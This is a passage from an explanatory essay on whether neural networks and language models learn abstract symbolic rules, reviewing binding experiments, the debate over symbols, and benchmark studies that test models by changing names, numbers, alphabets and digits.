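Li and Webb also trained networks on problems such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words. They estimated the binding identifiers for the first and second pair, exchanged them at the final token, and measured how often the model then gave the other entity's attribute (the flip rate). The entities in this test had not been used to estimate the identifiers, but they had probably appeared in the model's training data.

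The flip rate was 100% when tokens could be either entities or attributes, and 44% when every token was tied to one of these roles. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five, and close to 100% with all the larger vocabularies. A vocabulary of five allows at most several hundred problems, so a network could store the answers. The fully connected network again reached 100%. Diversity therefore also matters for binding, although tying tokens to roles lowered the flip rate less than it did for ABA and ABB.

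### Symbols, approximations or neither

Researchers disagree about whether such mechanisms count as symbolic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025; published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026) describes a range of possibilities, from networks that simply implement traditional symbol systems to networks that work so differently that theories of the mind should give up symbols. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie in between.

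Marcus, who describes abstract rules in terms of variables, argues in the Noema article *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that how a system arises is a separate question from how it works. By that standard, the mechanism in Llama can be symbolic even though the model learned it.

Yang and colleagues take a similar view of what the model does. They see their findings as evidence that abstract reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but that designers don't have to build it in. They also accept that transformers have useful built-in features, because attention compares tokens and keeps the basis for selecting information separate from the information itself. Li and Webb's altered networks suggest that neither feature is essential, though Marcus could still point to the shared embedding table.

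Geiger and colleagues call their networks non-symbolic, and argue that important parts of symbolic reasoning can come from learning without built-in symbols. This is closer to Yang and colleagues' position than it sounds, because Yang and colleagues use "symbolic" to describe what the network has learned, while Geiger and colleagues use "non-symbolic" to describe the network and the way it learns. Evidence about a trained model's attention heads cannot settle this difference in wording.

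Researchers can more easily test whether a network implements symbols exactly or only approximates them. Geiger and colleagues' fully connected networks only approximate equality. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that Llama probably approximates the three stages, because the heads' outputs contain traces of the tokens. In the extended version, they add the classifier that works on entirely different tokens and leave the question open.

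The classifier shows that a token-independent code exists, but later layers may also use the traces of the tokens. Wessel's transfers between prompts with different tokens test this more directly, and the results differed between models. That stage can reasonably be described as an exact implementation in Llama 3.1-8B, while an approximate one fits Gemma and Qwen better. These results fit Shea's view that steps can be more or less content-general. Yang and colleagues also found that the placeholder code was weaker when Llama-3.1 70B answered incorrectly, which suggests that its strength varies between prompts. People's reasoning is not perfectly abstract either, since the content of an argument affects how well they judge its logic.

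Griffiths and colleagues propose separating two levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes the steps it takes to solve that problem. For example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how. Similarly, the ABA rule can describe a network's task even if no step inside the network applies it. On this view, symbols are still useful for describing the problems that minds solve. But people's ability to combine ideas or learn rules quickly is no longer good evidence that they think in symbols, because networks without built-in symbols can do both.

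That argument depends on what the networks do inside. If Llama follows ABA by processing placeholders, its success is not evidence that people follow such rules without them. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, and say that a better understanding of how networks implement symbol systems could support symbolic explanations at the algorithmic level. The three stages are a good candidate for such an explanation, at least in one simple task. Taylor Webb is an author of the Griffiths paper and of both studies of the mechanism, so the two positions are evidently compatible. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* develops a language for writing symbolic programs to work out which mechanisms would let a transformer process symbols reliably.

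Even a complete account of how Llama follows abstract rules would not settle how people acquire them. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions, including computer code and other products of symbol systems. For ABA and ABB, Li and Webb's models needed about 100,000 different examples to reach a flip rate of 100%, while the infants heard 16.

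## Language models tested with changed names and symbols

Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data or internal states of the language models that most people use. But they can take a problem that a model solves, change only the names, numbers or alphabet, and check whether the model solves the new version. If the model has learned an abstract rule for the problem, replacing "Sophie" with "Omar" should not affect whether it solves the problem.

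The results of such tests are harder to interpret than those of training experiments:

- The model may have memorised the original problem, or may even have seen the changed one.
- A changed number can make a problem harder. Most people find 7 × 10 easier than 7 × 13.
- A familiar name can carry information. A question about a famous singer brings to mind facts that a question about "Lauren" does not.
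- Many models give varying answers to the same prompt, so an answer might have changed anyway.

Names in these tests usually consist of familiar tokens, so the tests mostly involve familiar symbols in new combinations, not unseen symbols.

### Word problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics questions that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates. For example, "Omar buys 6 bags of 14 apples and gives away 9" would become a template with placeholders for the name, the fruit and the three numbers, plus a condition that the person cannot give away more fruit than they have. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

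The table shows some of the results. For the last column, the researchers also added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

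Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Harder arithmetic probably explains little of the difference, because the new numbers were only slightly larger and the two models tested on addition could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original questions leaked into the models' training data. They also conclude that language models match patterns from their training and do not reason formally. That conclusion is too strong for the best models in the table, since GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points and o1-mini did slightly better on the new versions.

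Even the larger drops are uncertain. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a drop of 6 points could be due to chance. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected to the original analysis because it treated the 88% as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under the test that Ivanova's group prefers.

The scores also varied between test sets, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. A model with an 82% chance of getting each question right would vary about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points compared with the measured 3.4. But most of the models were set to choose the likeliest token every time, so they should always give the same answer to the same question. The variation in their scores must have come from the new names and numbers, so these details mattered for at least some questions.

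The irrelevant clauses hurt performance far more. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted these five from the total. This is a serious error, but the test measures whether a model can identify the relevant facts, rather than how it handles renaming.

### Linda, Bob and the racing bunnies

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, looked for words that help or mislead a model even though they don't affect the logic of the problem. Many of their problems were based on a famous question about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Many people choose the second option, but it cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

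The researchers gave each model pairs of problems that differed only in the chosen words. Let n₁₂ be the number of pairs in which the model solved only the original, and n₂₁ the number in which it solved only the changed version. If the wording doesn't matter, the two numbers should be about equal. The test statistic is

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂).

Suppose a model solves only the original in 60 pairs and only the changed version in 30. Then z = −30/√90, or about −3.2, and a difference this large would rarely happen by chance.

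| Change | Pairs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Linda" becomes "Bob" in a worked example before the question | 500 | All models did worse |
| A celebrity's name becomes an ordinary one | 100 | All models did better |
| "All" and "some" are dropped or reworded in a logical argument | 200 | Most models did worse |
| The argument cites a respected university or news organisation | 200 | Significant effect in about half of the tests |

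The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In another test, GPT-4 and Claude did worse on a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses when researchers replaced the horses with other animals, such as bunnies.

The effect of the name "Linda" is good evidence of an input-specific mapping, because the name helps only a model that associates it with the famous problem. The effect of celebrity names is weaker evidence. In one question, the model had to judge whether a singer's first show was more likely to flop, or to flop before the tour went on to sell over a million tickets. Knowing that the singer is Taylor Swift makes the second option sound plausible, and a person could make the same mistake.

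Jiang and colleagues conclude that models rely primarily on such words. Their test cannot establish this, because it shows whether changing the wording shifts accuracy in a consistent direction, not how much of a model's success depends on the wording. With 500 pairs, even a modest effect can be statistically significant.

### Altered alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, a solver sees one string change into another and has to change a third in the same way. If "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "i j k" should become "i j l". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched human accuracy on such problems.

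Critics tested whether the models depended on the ordinary alphabet. Suppose a prompt gives the alphabet as k, f, t, b, m, q. If "k f t" becomes "k f b", then "f t b" should become "f t m". A model that still uses the ordinary order would answer "f t c".

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the criticism. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and separately Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, found that changes to the problems lowered GPT-3's or GPT-4's performance but did not affect people's. Mitchell is also an author of the 2025 paper, so this summary comes from one side of the dispute.

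Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that the altered problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar order. They reported that GPT-4 could solve such problems when allowed to write and run code. This reasonably supports the view that the model can find the rule, since code can do the counting but the model still has to work out what to count. It does not show that GPT-4 could apply the rule unaided, as the people in these studies did.

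### Correct answers from unintended rules

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Beger and colleagues therefore asked models to state their rule as well as their answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "same". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour.

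One puzzle requires picking the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the digits that occurred least often and chose the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it depends on which digit stands for which colour, so it would fail if the colours were given different digits.

The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand. The table covers only correct answers.

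| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that does not fit the examples | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because many people gave unclear rules or none. It rises to 9% without those answers, and would be 26% if all of them relied on unintended or incorrect rules. The 26% figure seems unlikely, so people probably relied on the intended ideas more often than the models did. People also saw pictures instead of digits, so they were not tempted to use numerical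 order.

Some of the stated rules were lists of cases, one for each example. In a puzzle about completing a shape, o3 linked each final shape to the number of coloured cells in that example and ignored the grey template that showed what the shape should be. Such a list describes a mapping specific to those inputs. It can still give a correct answer by coincidence, especially if only a few answers are plausible. Beger and colleagues count these lists with the other unintended rules, not separately.

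A stated rule may not describe how the model found its answer. The rules matched the models' answers in over 90% of cases, whether or not the answers were correct. But when the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category in all three runs for only about 55% of the puzzles. A single stated rule is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do.

Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 was given the puzzles as pictures, it solved only 29.2% of them but described the intended rule for 40.0%. Many of its errors came from misreading the grid.

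### Replacing the digits

Beger and colleagues also ran a more direct renaming test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits in puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two harder sets of the same kind, with symbols such as "!", "?" and "&". The digits' values had no meaning in the puzzles, so a solver with an abstract rule should have done equally well with either set of characters.

| Puzzles | Digits, two runs | Other symbols, two runs |
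|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The researchers suggest that training on such puzzles made GPT-5.2 rely too heavily on the digits. GPT-5.2 also gave inconsistent answers to renamed logical formulas in the tests by Işık and Li. But the switch to punctuation marks could also have made the puzzles harder in other ways, because these marks rarely stand for colours in ordinary text and a model may split rows of them into tokens less regularly than rows of digits. Shuffling the ten digits among the colours would avoid both problems. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with the new symbols, so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

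### Repeated questions and close variants

The most recent models rarely fail simple questions, but they sometimes fail close variants. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four related questions that are easy for people. Three questions in each group vary the first, with changes such as new names, reordered clauses or a different picture. They ran 18 models six times on every question and used the results to estimate how often a model would be right four times in a row.

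The five best models were GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. They scored between 96% and 98% on single tries. The table below gives the averages under increasingly strict standards. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Requirement | Average for the five best models |
|---|---|
| One correct answer to one question | 96.9% |
| Four correct answers to the same question | 95.5% |
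| Four correct answers to each of four related questions | 85.8% |
| The same, if the four questions were unrelated | About 83% |

Repeating a question lowers the score by only 1.3 points, while adding the variants lowers it by another 9.7. Most of the second drop occurs because a model that passes each question 95.5% of the time has four chances to fail instead of one. If the models always passed or failed all four questions in a group together, the score would have stayed near 95.5%. The actual score is much closer to the score expected for four unrelated questions.

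When one of the 12 best models made an error in a group of four variants of a question, it usually had trouble with only one of them. The changed names may not be the cause, however. Different models often failed the same variant, and in one group 15 of the 18 models did so. Some variants are probably harder in ways the researchers did not intend, for example because one object partly hides another.

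Visual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On groups of mathematical and rule-following tasks, the five best models met the strictest standard between 92.5% and 98.3% of the time. Results can depend on how long a model is allowed to reason. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on these groups at its high reasoning setting but 55.1% at its low one.

The closest parallel to the Linda effect is when a model gives the textbook answer to a riddle with a crucial detail changed. This kind of error, together with accepting a false premise in a question, accounted for about 8% of wrong answers and less than 1% of all answers from the 18 models, even though Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that at least one earlier model got wrong.

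### Training models to restate a problem

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained small models to work with abstract symbols before calculating an answer. Suppose that Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older. The method has four steps:

1. Another language model finds the relevant numbers and replaces them with symbols, so that Li is "in0" and Jung is "in1" years older.
2. The trained model reasons in words and symbols, and concludes that Jung's age is out0 = in0 + in1.
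3. A simple program extracts the equation.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back and gets 14.

If only the numbers change and the first step works, the trained model receives the same input as before. Much of the robustness to new numbers is therefore built in, rather like the relational bottleneck in earlier networks. The names remain in the text, so the model still has to learn to ignore them.

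The models first learned from worked examples and then from rewards. One reward was for a correct final answer. Another was for an equation close to the reference:

reward = maximum × (1 − number of edits / length of the longer equation).

For example, "out0 = in0 − in1" has five parts, one of which is wrong, so it earns 80% of the maximum.

The table compares the method with ordinary step-by-step prompting on the 100 original questions from GSM-Symbolic and their changed versions. The last column shows results on GSM-Plus, another set of altered GSM8K questions.

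| Model | Method | Original questions | New names and numbers | Distracting facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Prompting | 38.0% | 34.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | AbstRaL | 44.0% | 44.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Prompting | 95.0% | 87.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | AbstRaL | 91.0% | 90.2% | 82.3% |

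The smaller model improved on every measure. For the larger model, the drop caused by new names and numbers shrank from 7.3 points to 0.8, but 4 points of that reduction came from doing worse on the original questions. Gao and colleagues suggest that the method may reduce the model's reliance on questions it has already seen, which would explain both changes.

The outside tools contributed little. When the trained model did every step itself, accuracy on the changed questions fell by 1 point for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one. Leaving out the rewards lowered accuracy much more, to 29.6% for the smaller model and 78.5% for the larger. Training the models to write the equation directly, without reasoning in words, gave even lower accuracy, at 23.1% and 69.3%.

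The larger model also improved from 43.7% to 54.8% on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, so the training helped with more than school mathematics. Gao and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones such as GPT-4o had little room to improve on GSM-Symbolic.
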